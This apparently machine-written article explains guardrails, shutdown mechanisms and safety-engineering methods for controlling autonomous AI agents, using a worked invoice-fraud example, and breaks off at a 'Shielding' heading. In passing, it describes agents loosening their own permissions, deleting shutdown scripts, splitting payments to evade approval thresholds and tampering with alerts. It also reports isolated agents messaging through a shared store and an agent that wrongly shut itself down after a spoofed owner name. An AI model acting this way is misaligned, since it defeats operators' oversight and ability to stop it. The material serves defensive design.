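# Guardrails and shutdown mechanisms for controlling autonomous AI systems

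## Guardrails, shutdown and the difference between them

An autonomous AI system, or agent, pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with little human involvement. For example, an agent with access to a shop's software can cancel an order instead of explaining how to do it, as a chatbot would. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, likewise describes agents as systems that plan and take autonomous actions affecting real-world systems. Agents vary in how autonomous they are. Some only propose an action and wait for a person to approve it, while others run continuously and a person can at most override them. The most autonomous agents are the hardest to control because nobody looks at most of what they do.

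A guardrail checks, limits, changes or blocks an autonomous AI system's individual actions while the system keeps running. A shutdown mechanism, popularly called a "kill switch", ends or suspends the operation of the system or a defined part of it. The companion report on agents in Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a separate principle for each, "Runtime Assurance" for guardrails and "Interruptibility" for shutdown. The separation makes sense because a guardrail has to distinguish good actions from bad ones, while a shutdown mechanism stops both.

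### The model and the program around it

A language model only produces text. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) describes the program, called a harness, that turns this text into action. The harness sends the model a request, reads the reply, carries out the actions specified in it, sends back the results, and repeats this until the work is done. It also holds the accounts and permissions. Joshi, who built a harness, treats the model's reply as "a request, not a decision". *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) presents a design for coding agents in which each such request consists of a tool's name and concrete arguments. For example, a request might name the tool "pay" and give a supplier, an amount and an account number. The harness checks whether the agent may do this in a record of permissions kept outside the conversation, rather than inferring permission from the request.

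This division matters for stopping a system because the model may well write that it refuses to stop. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how people halt machines and AI systems, Perez (2026) points out that such a refusal has no effect unless the program executes a command that follows from it, such as one that deletes the shutdown script. Whether anyone can halt the system therefore depends on what the program is permitted to do and who controls those permissions, as well as on what the model writes. The program is conventional software, and conventional measures work on it. An operator can revoke a credential (a password or digital key), close an account or cut a connection, whatever the model writes.

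The argument holds only as long as the agent cannot change its own permissions. An agent with a general-purpose command line on the machine that stores its settings could run a command that loosens those permissions. Joshi lists a case of this kind among those that break a permission system, but describes it as "Believed", not tested. Formal and experimental work has addressed the separate question of whether a model would have any reason to try.

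### What a guardrail does to an action

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) defines a runtime guardrail as a mechanism that can allow, deny, delay, escalate or reshape an action. Suppose a company's agent reads incoming invoices, matches them to purchase orders and pays them from the company's bank account. When the model generates a payment request, the program can respond in any of these five ways.

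| Response | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|
| Allow | The supplier is on the approved list and the amount matches the order, so the payment goes out. |
| Deny | The supplier is not on the list, and the program refuses the payment. |
| Delay | A first payment to a new supplier waits until the next morning. |
| Change | The invoice asks for €1,200 against an order with €1,000 outstanding, and the program cuts the payment to €1,000. |
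| Refer to a person | The payment exceeds €5,000 and waits for a manager's approval. |

The supplier list and the €5,000 threshold come from Koch's case study of a purchasing agent. Both make good guardrails because the program has the relevant facts before it acts and the rule leaves little room for interpretation. Koch would also reserve such rules for cases where later review would come too late. Fair ranking of suppliers cannot be written as a check that runs before each action, so Koch leaves it to design, audits and human review. A supplier list is much easier to enforce if the agent has only purchasing tools.

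Referring an action to a person may not be the safest of the five responses, at least when requests are frequent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the AI developer's coding agent approve 97% of the permission requests they see. Anthropic also had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which may have made them careless. Even so, a person answering the fiftieth routine request of the day is a weak safeguard. The experiment provides little evidence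 about people who see few requests, such as a manager who reviews three large payments a week.

### Shutdown and the forms in between

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines a kill switch as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that people believe to be contributing to an ongoing harmful or unwanted event. Operators also have options between blocking one action and shutting everything down. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill that has not become law, gives a fairly full list. An operator might throttle the system by slowing it or reducing its computing power, disable one capability, suspend a single account or pattern of use, suspend the whole system, or shut it down. The operator might also move whatever depends on the system to a backup or an earlier version, although this is more a fallback than a way to stop the system.

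Throttling the invoice agent could limit it to ten payments an hour. Withdrawing its payment tool would let it read and sort invoices but not pay them. Pausing it would keep its half-finished work in place until someone lets it continue. Suspending one pattern of use could block payments to foreign accounts while the agent continues its other work.

The line between these measures and guardrails is not sharp, but a workable test is whether the control assesses each action on its merits. The supplier list does, so it is a guardrail. Withdrawing the payment tool blocks good and bad payments alike, so it is a partial stop. Some systems combine the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that blocks a risky action and returns the reason to the agent, which then looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the program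 stops the model and asks the user what to do, or ends the process if there is no user to ask.

A stop must also halt the agent's pending and running work. According to Joshi, once the program has accepted a stop, it must not start any more tools or send any more requests to the model. It must withdraw any open request for approval, or a late click on "Allow" will still run the step. It must also stop any other agents that the stopped agent started. Joshi's own program failed in one of its modes. When the user interrupted a 30-second command, the program immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but the command ran to completion in all three trials, so such a report is weak evidence that anything has stopped.

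### Six places to halt a running agent

This kind of agent runs on equipment and services that belong to several firms. Perez distinguishes six places where someone can halt it, but halting it at any one of them leaves something running.

1. The model. Its provider stops it from producing new output. The program may still carry out instructions that the model has already issued.
2. The tool interfaces, through which the program reaches banks, mailboxes and databases. The deployer, meaning the company that uses the agent, usually controls these. If it cuts off one tool, the program may retry, substitute another tool or take another route to the same result.
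3. The program's server. The deployer or its cloud operator can shut it down. The model remains available to everyone else who calls it, and someone can start the program again on another machine.
4. The model's servers. The model provider controls these as well. When they stop answering, the program keeps running, with its earlier tool calls still under way. It may even treat the halt as an ordinary outage and switch to a backup model, which some such programs do by design.
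5. The processors. A chip maker or a regulator could withhold access to them, but existing export controls govern who acquires the chips and not what the chips do afterwards. Hall, in *What even is an AI kill switch?*, reports a proposal by Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, for a "keep-alive" signal: each chip would need a message from the authorities every minute and would cease to operate without it. That reverses the usual default, because the system then stops unless someone acts to keep it going.
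6. The power supply. A utility or the data center can cut it. This halts only the equipment on that supply and may corrupt the logs that investigators would need.

Perez describes the list as schematic, and it can already be extended. In July 2026, some 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation during a security test exchanged messages through a shared store of software components. Closing that channel would have been another way to interrupt them.

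The places also differ in how much else shuts down with the agent. Feldgoise and colleagues compare cutting power to one chip with cutting power to a whole data center, and advise finding the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. That requires knowing where the agent runs and who controls the equipment there. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation told Hall that a local cutoff is probably trivial ("You literally unplug a cable") but that a global one would be almost impossible.

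None of the six halts undoes what the agent has already done elsewhere. Stopping the agent prevents further commands but does not change records that other parties keep, such as an email on the recipient's server or a payment in the books of two banks. To reverse a payment, somebody has to take a new action, such as asking the bank to recall the money, and the recall may fail. A payment that the agent scheduled for tomorrow will still go out unless the bank cancels it.

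### Two kinds of error, and how to compare the controls

Either control can miss a danger or trip when there is none. Anthropic measured both errors for the automated check in its coding agent. A fast filter, tuned to block when in doubt, blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. When a slower check reviewed everything the filter flagged, false trips fell to 0.4% and misses rose to 17%. The 0.4% figure comes from 10,000 real actions, but the 17% figure comes from only 52, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

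An error rate that is acceptable for a guardrail can be too high for a shutdown mechanism, because a false trip has different consequences in each. In Anthropic's system, a false trip usually leads to one retry. If each false trip ended the session instead, and errors occurred independently on 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 200 harmless actions would have a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, chance of being ended unnecessarily.

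Stops that people operate can also go unused in an emergency or be triggered needlessly, which Perez illustrates with escalators. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button before a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Yet pressing the button needlessly can throw riders off their feet. Agents can also shut down needlessly. In one case that Perez cites, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

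Besides their errors, controls can be compared by how early they act, how much useful work they disrupt, and what they depend on. A guardrail can act before a harmful action happens, which matters most when the harm is irreversible, whereas a stop usually waits until someone has noticed a problem. A guardrail's intervention blocks one action or causes a short delay, although many small delays add up. A stop ends all the useful work of whatever it halts, and Vermeer doubts that companies have the incentive to use one even where it is trivial to build.

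A guardrail works only if someone has foreseen the general kind of danger and every action passes through the check. A shutdown mechanism can work without anyone knowing what the agent is doing wrong, but someone must be watching, have the authority to act, and be able to reach the right places in time. Both fail if they run inside the same program and that program is faulty.

### The invoice agent under a limit and under a stop

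Suppose a fraudster sends the invoice agent twelve invoices for €4,800 each. They list an approved supplier's name but the fraudster's bank account, and the agent wrongly matches them to open orders. From 9:00, it sends one payment every two minutes. Each payment is below €5,000, so none goes to a manager.

Under a spending limit of €20,000 a day, four payments totalling €19,200 go out, and at 9:08 the program denies the fifth without anyone having to notice a problem. The agent goes on reading and sorting invoices. A genuine bill for €3,000 that arrives at noon would also exceed the limit, so it has to wait, which is a false trip that does fairly little harm. But the limit resets each morning. If nobody looks into the denied payments and the agent tries them again, four more go out on the second day and the last four on the third, and the company has lost the whole €57,600.

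With a stop and no limit, the loss depends on when the accountant acts. If she notices at 9:05 and halts the payments, three have gone out, totaling €14,400, which is less than the limit would have let through. By 9:15, eight have gone out, totaling €38,400. If she is in a meeting until 9:30, all twelve have gone out and the stop saves nothing. Stopping the payments also delays the genuine invoices until someone pays them by hand. The agent can keep sorting the mail if she withdraws its payment tool instead of shutting down its server.

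With both controls in place, the denied payment at 9:08 can alert the accountant. She then has until the next morning, rather than two minutes, to find the fraud and withdraw the payment tool. The loss stays at €19,200 unless the bank recalls some of the money.

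## What safety engineering teaches about limits and stops

A safety engineer would first ask whether the invoice agent needs to make payments at all. Engineers try to remove a hazard (a potential source of harm) before they guard against it, and they treat the emergency stop as a backup. A guardrail and a stop together can give much less protection than their separate failure rates suggest, and engineers have methods for estimating the combined protection.

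### Removing a hazard before guarding against it

The *Hierarchy of Controls* from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety, ranks five kinds of control by how well they generally work. The table lists them from most to least effective, with a version of each for the invoice agent.

| Level | In a workshop | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Change the process so that it needs no toxic solvent. | The agent sorts and matches invoices, and an accountant makes every payment. |
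| Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent. | The agent gets a tool that can pay only bank accounts already on file. |
| Engineering controls | Enclose the process and extract the fumes. | The program enforces a daily spending limit. |
| Administrative controls | Train the staff and rotate them. | A manager approves payments above €5,000. |
| Personal protective equipment | Give the staff respirators. | Insurance covers part of any fraud. |

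The analogy in the last row is loose, because a respirator prevents an injury, while insurance only pays for a loss. Substitution would have prevented the whole fraud in the earlier example, because a tool that could pay only accounts on file would have sent the fraudster nothing.

The first three levels rank highest because they work without much human interaction, according to a 2015 NIOSH infographic. A manager's approval is on the fourth level. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which illustrates how such a control can weaken with repetition.

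From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers of physical machines to follow a similar order. They must eliminate hazards or, where that is impossible, minimise them, and then protect people from the remaining risks before relying on warnings and training. Koch takes much the same view of software agents, arguing that filtering the actions of an agent with broad access to tools usually cannot make it safe.

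The word "guardrail" is used for AI controls that fail in different ways, such as training, a filter on the model's text or a spending limit. A roadside guardrail is a single object whose one job is to hold back a car, whatever the driver intended. The University of York's *AI Guardrails* (2024), a white paper that applies safety engineering to AI, finds the metaphor misleading and looks for more specific ways to control risk.

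The white paper distinguishes controls inside the model from controls outside it. Training the invoice agent's model to distrust unfamiliar bank accounts would be an inside control, which would make bad payment requests rarer but could still fail on any given invoice. A spending limit in the program is an outside control and applies to every request, whatever the model has learned.

The white paper also applies a five-level hierarchy of controls to a drone, a chatbot and an AI system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shop can use the top level by keeping its chatbot away from medical questions altogether, but a hospital that wants help with sepsis has to accept some medical risk and rely more on the lower levels.

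### How a machine stops

Schneider Electric's *What are the 3 stop categories according to EN60204-1?* summarises the three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, a standard on the electrical equipment of machines. The categories differ in what happens to the power supply of the actuators (the motors and cylinders that move the machine).

- **Category 0** cuts the power at once, and the machine comes to rest without further control.
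- **Category 1** keeps the power on until the machine has come to a controlled stop, then cuts it.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Cutting a machine's power immediately is not always the quickest or safest way to stop it. A heavy saw blade with an electric brake may spin for longer if the brake loses power too. Killing an AI agent's program mid-task resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the program cancel its open requests before the operator revokes its credentials resembles category 1. Pausing the agent with its memory and permissions intact resembles category 2.

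The standard, as quoted in a product manual from the electric motor maker JVL, requires an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1. A risk assessment of the machine determines which. By the same reasoning, pausing an agent but letting it keep its bank credentials would be an ordinary stop and would not be enough in an emergency.

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out what an emergency stop must do. A single human action must be enough to trigger it. It must be available at all times and override all other functions in every operating mode, without impairing protective functions such as fire suppression or the release of trapped people. The machine must stay stopped until somebody deliberately resets the control, and the reset must not restart the machine.

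ISO also requires that nobody should have to consider the effects before deciding to press the button, which is a harder rule to meet. The designer therefore has to work out beforehand how the machine can stop without creating new hazards. This may mean shutting it down in a fixed sequence or keeping the power on to a magnet that holds a workpiece. The accountant in the earlier example had no such button, because she had to choose between withdrawing the payment tool and shutting down the server.

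Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that the standards class an emergency stop as a complementary measure because it does nothing to keep people away from the danger. ISO forbids designers to use it as a substitute for other safeguards, and the European Union has the same rule for machinery. The EU also does not require an emergency stop on machines where it would not lessen the risk. Where machines work together, the stop must also halt related equipment whose continued operation could be dangerous. Joshi asks the same of a stop for AI agents.

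### An escalator, a process plant and a railway

The right way to stop depends on the machine, and Perez compares three kinds. The simplest is an escalator. Anyone nearby can see the hazard and is allowed to press the emergency button, which usually makes riders safer. The button works at once, but for routine halts some escalators also have a "glide stop" that slows the steps gently over 60 inches (about 1.5 metres).

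Washington's transit authority did not publicise the emergency stop buttons on its escalators because it feared that pranksters would use them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled them. Boston's authority ran a campaign about its buttons after the death described earlier. When the same escalator trapped another rider in July 2026, someone pressed the button within about two minutes, far sooner than in February. Two incidents are too few to show that the campaign made the difference.

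Operators of a process plant, such as a refinery or a chemical works, cannot safely stop everything at once. The plant holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction. If a power cut stops the cooling pumps as well as the feed, the reaction may run out of control and release the gas the operators wanted to contain. They therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order that engineers worked out in advance.

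Process plants have several layers of protection. The first is an operator's response to an alarm. If that fails, an automatic shutdown follows, with relief valves and physical containment as further backup. A safety instrumented system, made up of sensors, logic and shutdown valves, performs the automatic shutdown. When a measured condition such as pressure crosses a threshold, the system drives the plant to a safe state. The standard IEC 61511 covers how engineers specify such a system and how reliable it has to be. In a common design, a loss of power or signal also drives the plant towards the safe state, so a broken wire causes an unnecessary shutdown instead of leaving the plant unprotected.

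A safety instrumented system shuts a process down automatically, so it depends on the right measurement and working logic. In 2017, investigators found malware, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down.

Failures can be harder to notice in the safety layer that depends on people. At DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, in 2014, the control room received several high-pressure alarms. The operators blamed a familiar condensate problem, and the toxic gas methyl mercaptan killed four workers.

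Fewer people also have the authority to shut down a plant than to stop an escalator. After a fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery in 2012, California gave every refinery employee the authority to recommend a shutdown, but only the qualified operator in charge of a unit may order one. Leaving the decision to the operator delays the shutdown when someone else sees the danger first. It makes sense only because a badly executed shutdown is itself dangerous.

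On a railway, stopping one train changes what the trains behind it can safely do. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three quarters of a mile and lay detonators, small charges that went off under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop and then proceed cautiously. If no further signal followed, he had to treat its absence as a danger signal. The proposed "keep-alive" signal for AI chips would use the same default, with a missing signal treated as a reason to stop.

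Stopping a train immediately can be wrong for the network and the passengers, so modern passenger alarms apply the brakes only if the train is at a platform. Between stations, the alarm alerts the driver, who may continue to the next platform so that people can get off safely. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled a carriage, passengers pulled the alarm and saw no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. The alarm had worked as designed, but nobody had told the passengers this. Joshi's agent program had the opposite fault, since it reported a stop that had not happened. Both cases show that anyone who orders a stop needs to be told accurately what the order has done.

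According to Perez, AI agents combine features of all three. Halting an agent that only sorts the company's mail is about as safe as stopping an escalator. An agent halfway through moving a customer database needs an orderly shutdown, as a plant does. If other companies' agents are waiting for its output, someone has to tell them it has stopped, as the guard told the next train.

### Systems that are safe when off and systems that must keep working

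Stopping an AI system can itself cause harm. A drone that loses power falls, though a chatbot that stops answering usually harms nobody. In the University of York's *Human control of AI and autonomy* (2019), the safety engineer John McDermid argues that the choice of control should depend on this difference. An automatic off switch can work where switching off is acceptable and people are too slow. His example is a stock market that suspends trading in a share when its price leaves a set range. Designers then need good evidence that the switch will detect trouble and act in time.

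Other systems have to keep operating until they reach what McDermid calls a minimum risk state. A self-driving car may need a few tens of seconds to pull over. A ship may need several days to reach port, or it could hold its position until a crew fetches it. Designers of these systems have the hardest task, because they must show that the system can keep operating safely after a part has failed, possibly the AI itself. They need a fallback that works without the faulty part, because a stop button alone does not help them.

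Handing over to a person is one such fallback, but McDermid says the person needs enough time, the skill to intervene, and knowledge of the situation. Skills fade when automation takes over the routine work, as he expects in highly automated driving. The knowledge should also come from somewhere other than the AI system, or the person may just click "OK". An accountant who sees only the agent's own report that an invoice matches an order cannot independently catch a false match. She would need the supplier's bank details from the company's records.

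Even a system that has stopped may be unsafe. On 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. Perez recounts that the engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train on their own, so it also depended on air brakes, which a running locomotive kept supplied with air. That locomotive caught fire during the night. Firefighters shut off its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, in line with the railway's instructions. With the engine off, the air leaked away, and the train rolled into the town, derailed and exploded, killing 47 people.

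Switching off the burning locomotive was a sensible response to the fire, but it removed what was holding the train. Regulators in Canada and the United States then introduced rules on securing unattended trains. The European Union requires that a stopped part of a machine not drift dangerously and that a power failure not create a hazard. A company that wants to stop an AI agent should therefore know in advance what depends on it. For example, if the agent also renews the security certificates for the company's website, the site may fail weeks after a successful shutdown.

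### The arithmetic of layers

Layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, is a method for estimating how often an accident will get past several layers of safeguards. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) says the method has been in general use since a textbook appeared in 2001. Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong and how likely each independent layer is to fail (Himakuntala, *Creating a LOPA Project Report*). They multiply these numbers, as course slides from Purdue University show, because an accident happens only if every layer fails.

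With a guardrail and a stop, the formula is:

harm rate = rate of dangerous actions × chance that the guardrail misses × chance that the stop fails

Suppose an agent attempts 10 dangerous actions a year, the guardrail misses 1 in 20, and the stop fails 1 time in 10. The result is 10 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 0.05 harmful events a year, or one every twenty years on average. The figures are invented, but they show how two mediocre safeguards can give fairly good protection together.

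Engineers also work backwards from a tolerable accident rate to how reliable the safety instrumented system has to be (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*). If the company above tolerates one harmful event in a hundred years, or 0.01 a year, and the guardrail lets through 0.5 dangerous actions a year, the stop may fail at most 1 time in 50.

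To count as a layer, a safeguard must meet the requirements of IEC 61511, which GE's *LOPA Workflow* lists as independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. It must work even if the other safeguards have failed, address the particular danger, be reliable enough, and allow people to check that it works. A stop must also have time to act. It can be a second layer against a fraud that unfolds over half an hour, as in the invoice example, but not against a single irreversible transfer that goes through in a second. The stop's chance of failing is then close to 1, which leaves only the guardrail to prevent the transfer.

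The multiplication depends most on the guardrail and the stop failing independently. Suppose that in a fifth of the guardrail's misses the stop is certain to fail too, perhaps because the guardrail and the accountant's alert both rely on the same corrupted supplier record. The guardrail still misses 0.5 dangerous actions a year. The stop cannot prevent 0.1 of these, so all of that 0.1 causes harm. It fails 1 time in 10 on the other 0.4, which adds 0.04. The total is 0.14 harmful events a year, or about one every seven years, which is nearly three times the first estimate.

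Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a better stop does little to reduce it. If the stop failed only 1 time in 100, the total would fall from 0.14 to 0.104. The shared fault alone contributes 0.1, so no improvement to the stop could meet the target of 0.01. Giving the alert its own source of supplier data would bring the rate back to 0.05 with the original stop. Cutting the dangerous actions from 10 a year to 1, by elimination or substitution, would reduce the rate to 0.014 even with the shared fault in place, which is a good reason to start at the top of the hierarchy.

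*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how independent AI guardrails are, using 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block. One safeguard was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in an action's text, and the others were language models acting as judges. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Both missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the roughly 1.4% expected if their errors were independent (13.4% × 10.5%).

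The assumption of independence failed for pairs of judges. Two judges that each missed 10.5% of dangerous actions should have missed 1.1% together, but they missed 5.2%, so about half of the actions that got past one judge also got past the other. When Yang also counted referral to a person as a miss, any two judges were worth only 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers. The pattern persisted with a judge from another company, so changing suppliers is not a reliable way to gain independence. It is less clear why the judges fail together. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the overlap to hard cases, depending on the method.

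The University of York white paper warns against guarding a model with the same model, and Yang's results strengthen that warning. The different models Yang tested shared many misses, so a second copy of the agent's own model seems likely to share even more, although Yang did not test that arrangement. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) raise the same issue for seven techniques meant to make AI models themselves safe. If all seven failed under the same conditions, using several would protect no better than using one.

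A safeguard's accuracy on its own is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds to other safeguards. In Yang's strict count, an extra pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's misses by a fifth, but it caught none of the dangerous actions that a panel of three judges had missed. A blocklist of 50 patterns caught some of them, even though it missed 86% of dangerous actions when used alone. A company choosing a second guardrail would do better to test it on the first one's misses than to compare overall scores.

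### Where the comparison with machines breaks down

Engineers can estimate how often a valve will stick by testing many copies of it. An AI guardrail has no such stable failure rate, because how often it fails depends on the actions it checks. Yang's rules missed 6.1% of dangerous actions in a collection whose cases had been used to improve the rules, and 52.9% in another that covered unfamiliar kinds of work. Nobody in his test was trying to get past the rules. An attacker who knows them can write an action that none of them matches, and the rules will miss that action every time.

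For this reason, the figures in the layer formula have much weaker support for AI than for an industrial plant. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes the layered guardrails now common in industry as useful but mostly lacking formal proof of what they cover. Some narrower guardrails have mathematical guarantees under stated assumptions.

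The hazard itself can change too. A press exerts the same force from year to year, but a software update can make an agent more capable overnight. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that safeguards should always match the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. If the model outgrows them, the system should detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict what the model may do. Detecting it may take some effort, because a supplier can change a model without notice. In 50 of 112 batches, one of Yang's judges was a different version from the one he had requested, and in most of these only a record of the model behind each call revealed the change.

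Counting layers also misses accidents in which every part works as intended. The systems-thinking paper uses a different method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which engineers map who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller gets. They then look for commands that would be unsafe in some situation and trace how a controller might come to issue them. The method suits Lac-Mégantic, where the firefighters followed instructions and the fault lay in how the brakes depended on the engine. It doesn't produce an accident rate, though, so it complements the arithmetic rather than replacing it.

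The deepest difference between conventional machines and AI agents is that an agent can work against its controls. A train resists stopping only through its momentum, as Perez puts it, but a sufficiently capable agent can model the mechanism meant to halt it and act to defeat it. An agent might split one payment into three to stay under a €5,000 approval threshold. If it could also tamper with the alert that prompts the accountant to stop it, the agent would be the common cause of both failures, and multiplying their separate failure rates would badly understate the risk.

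## How a runtime guardrail can be proved to hold

Some guardrails have a mathematical proof that a system will never break a stated rule. The proof can hold even for an agent that works against its controls, because it assumes nothing about what the agent will try. It does assume that the guardrail's model of the world is accurate and that a safe action is always available. Engineers developed these methods for machines such as aircraft and robots, but the methods also apply to some rules a company might set for an AI agent.

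### A trusted fallback for an untrusted controller

Runtime assurance lets a controller that nobody can fully verify operate a system while a separate mechanism overrides its unsafe commands. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes several versions. One is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. Simplex repeats four steps for as long as the system runs.

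1. The main controller, which may be a neural network or a human pilot, proposes a command.
2. A monitor predicts the state that the system would reach if it carried out the command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the system safe from that state, the command goes through.
4. Otherwise, a switch discards the command and the fallback takes over. The fallback is a simpler controller, such as one that only brakes.

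A state is recoverable if the fallback can keep the system safe from there indefinitely. The proof requires the system to start in a recoverable state. Every command that passes the check or comes from the fallback leads to another recoverable state, so the system never leaves the recoverable states. The proof does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers can replace that controller without redoing the proof.

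The US Air Force's F-16 fighters carry a system of this kind, with the pilot as the main controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him three times to recover, but he was still unconscious. The system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

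Simplex protects only against faults in the main controller. Its guarantee holds only if the fallback and the switching logic run correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. *S3A* (2012) moves both to a separate processor to keep the equipment safe even when malware has infected the main controller. A spending check for an AI agent is likewise safer on a machine that the agent cannot alter.

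Engineers do not always have to verify the fallback in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the fallback's plans while the system runs. If the fallback fails to produce a new safe plan, the system can follow the last plan that passed the check. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

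### Braking for a wall

The monitor has to hand over to the fallback early enough. Suppose a driverless car approaches a wall at 15 m/s (54 km/h). Its brakes can slow it by 5 m/s every second, but they take half a second to respond.

distance before the brakes respond = 15 × 0.5 = 7.5 metres

braking distance = 15² ÷ (2 × 5) = 22.5 metres

The car needs 30 metres to stop, so the guardrail must act when the wall is 30 metres away. If it acts at 20 metres, the car covers 7.5 metres before the brakes respond, slows only to 10 m/s (36 km/h) over the remaining 12.5 metres, and hits the wall at that speed.

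At 20 metres, the car has not yet broken the rule against hitting the wall, but no command can now stop it from doing so. Hobbs and colleagues give the similar example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The guardrail therefore has to enforce a stricter rule than the one its designers care about, and that rule has to depend on speed. At 30 m/s, the car would need 105 metres to stop.

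The guardrail also needs a margin for the time between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common method of calculating this margin from how fast the system's state can change and how long each time step lasts. If the monitor checks the car every tenth of a second, the car travels 1.5 metres between checks, so the guardrail should act at 31.5 metres.

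A guardrail can keep a system safe only if the safe action it falls back on works. For a car, that action is stopping, so the guardrail depends on the brakes as much as an emergency stop does. If a wet road halves the braking to 2.5 m/s², the car needs 52.5 metres to stop. A guardrail that still assumes a dry road will act 30 metres from the wall, and the car will hit it at more than 10 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a proof based on a model becomes invalid when the real system departs significantly from that model. Designers can plan for the worst road they expect, but the guardrail will then brake earlier than necessary whenever the road is dry.

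Machines that cannot simply stop need another fallback. An aeroplane may fly in a circle known to be clear of obstacles, and a spacecraft may move to a safe orbit. The F-16's fallback is a pull-up, which does not work when the aircraft is too slow. The system's requirements therefore forbid the pull-up at low speed and oblige the system to tell the pilot that the manoeuvre is unavailable.

Acting too early is also a problem. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They had pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to set the timing. An automatic pull-up counts as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

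### Control barrier functions

A Simplex switch waits until the last safe moment and then applies the fallback in full, which in a car may mean slamming on the brakes. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the condition that the system must meet at every moment:

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

- **h** is the safety margin. It is positive when the system is safe, zero at the edge of the safe region and negative outside it. For the car, h can be the distance that would remain in front of it if it braked fully from now on. At 15 m/s, that is the distance to the wall minus 30 metres.
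- **dh/dt** is the rate at which the margin changes over time. It is negative while the margin is shrinking.
- **α** (alpha) is a function that the engineer chooses. It is zero when the margin is zero and increases with the margin.

The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate allowed falls to zero as the margin approaches zero. Suppose the engineer sets α(h) to half of h per second. The table shows what the condition requires of a car at each distance if it is still travelling at 15 m/s.

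| Distance to the wall | Margin h | Fastest the margin may shrink | Braking required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 metres | 30 metres | 15 m/s | None |
| 50 metres | 20 metres | 10 m/s | About 1.7 m/s² |
| 40 metres | 10 metres | 5 m/s | About 3.3 m/s² |
| 30 metres | 0 | 0 | The full 5 m/s² |

The function α determines how gradually the guardrail intervenes. If α(h) were twice h per second, the guardrail would not intervene until 37.5 metres and would then brake much harder.

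At each moment, the program takes the command that the main controller proposes and finds the nearest command that meets the condition. If the proposed command already meets it, the program leaves it unchanged. Ames and colleagues prove that a system controlled this way stays in the safe region and returns there if noise or a small modelling error pushes it out.

The proof requires that a permitted command exist in every state the system can reach. Finding a function h that ensures this is the hard part, especially for complicated systems. Engineers sometimes choose an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and calculate how close the system would come to danger if it began the manoeuvre now. That closest distance can then serve as h.

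### Shielding

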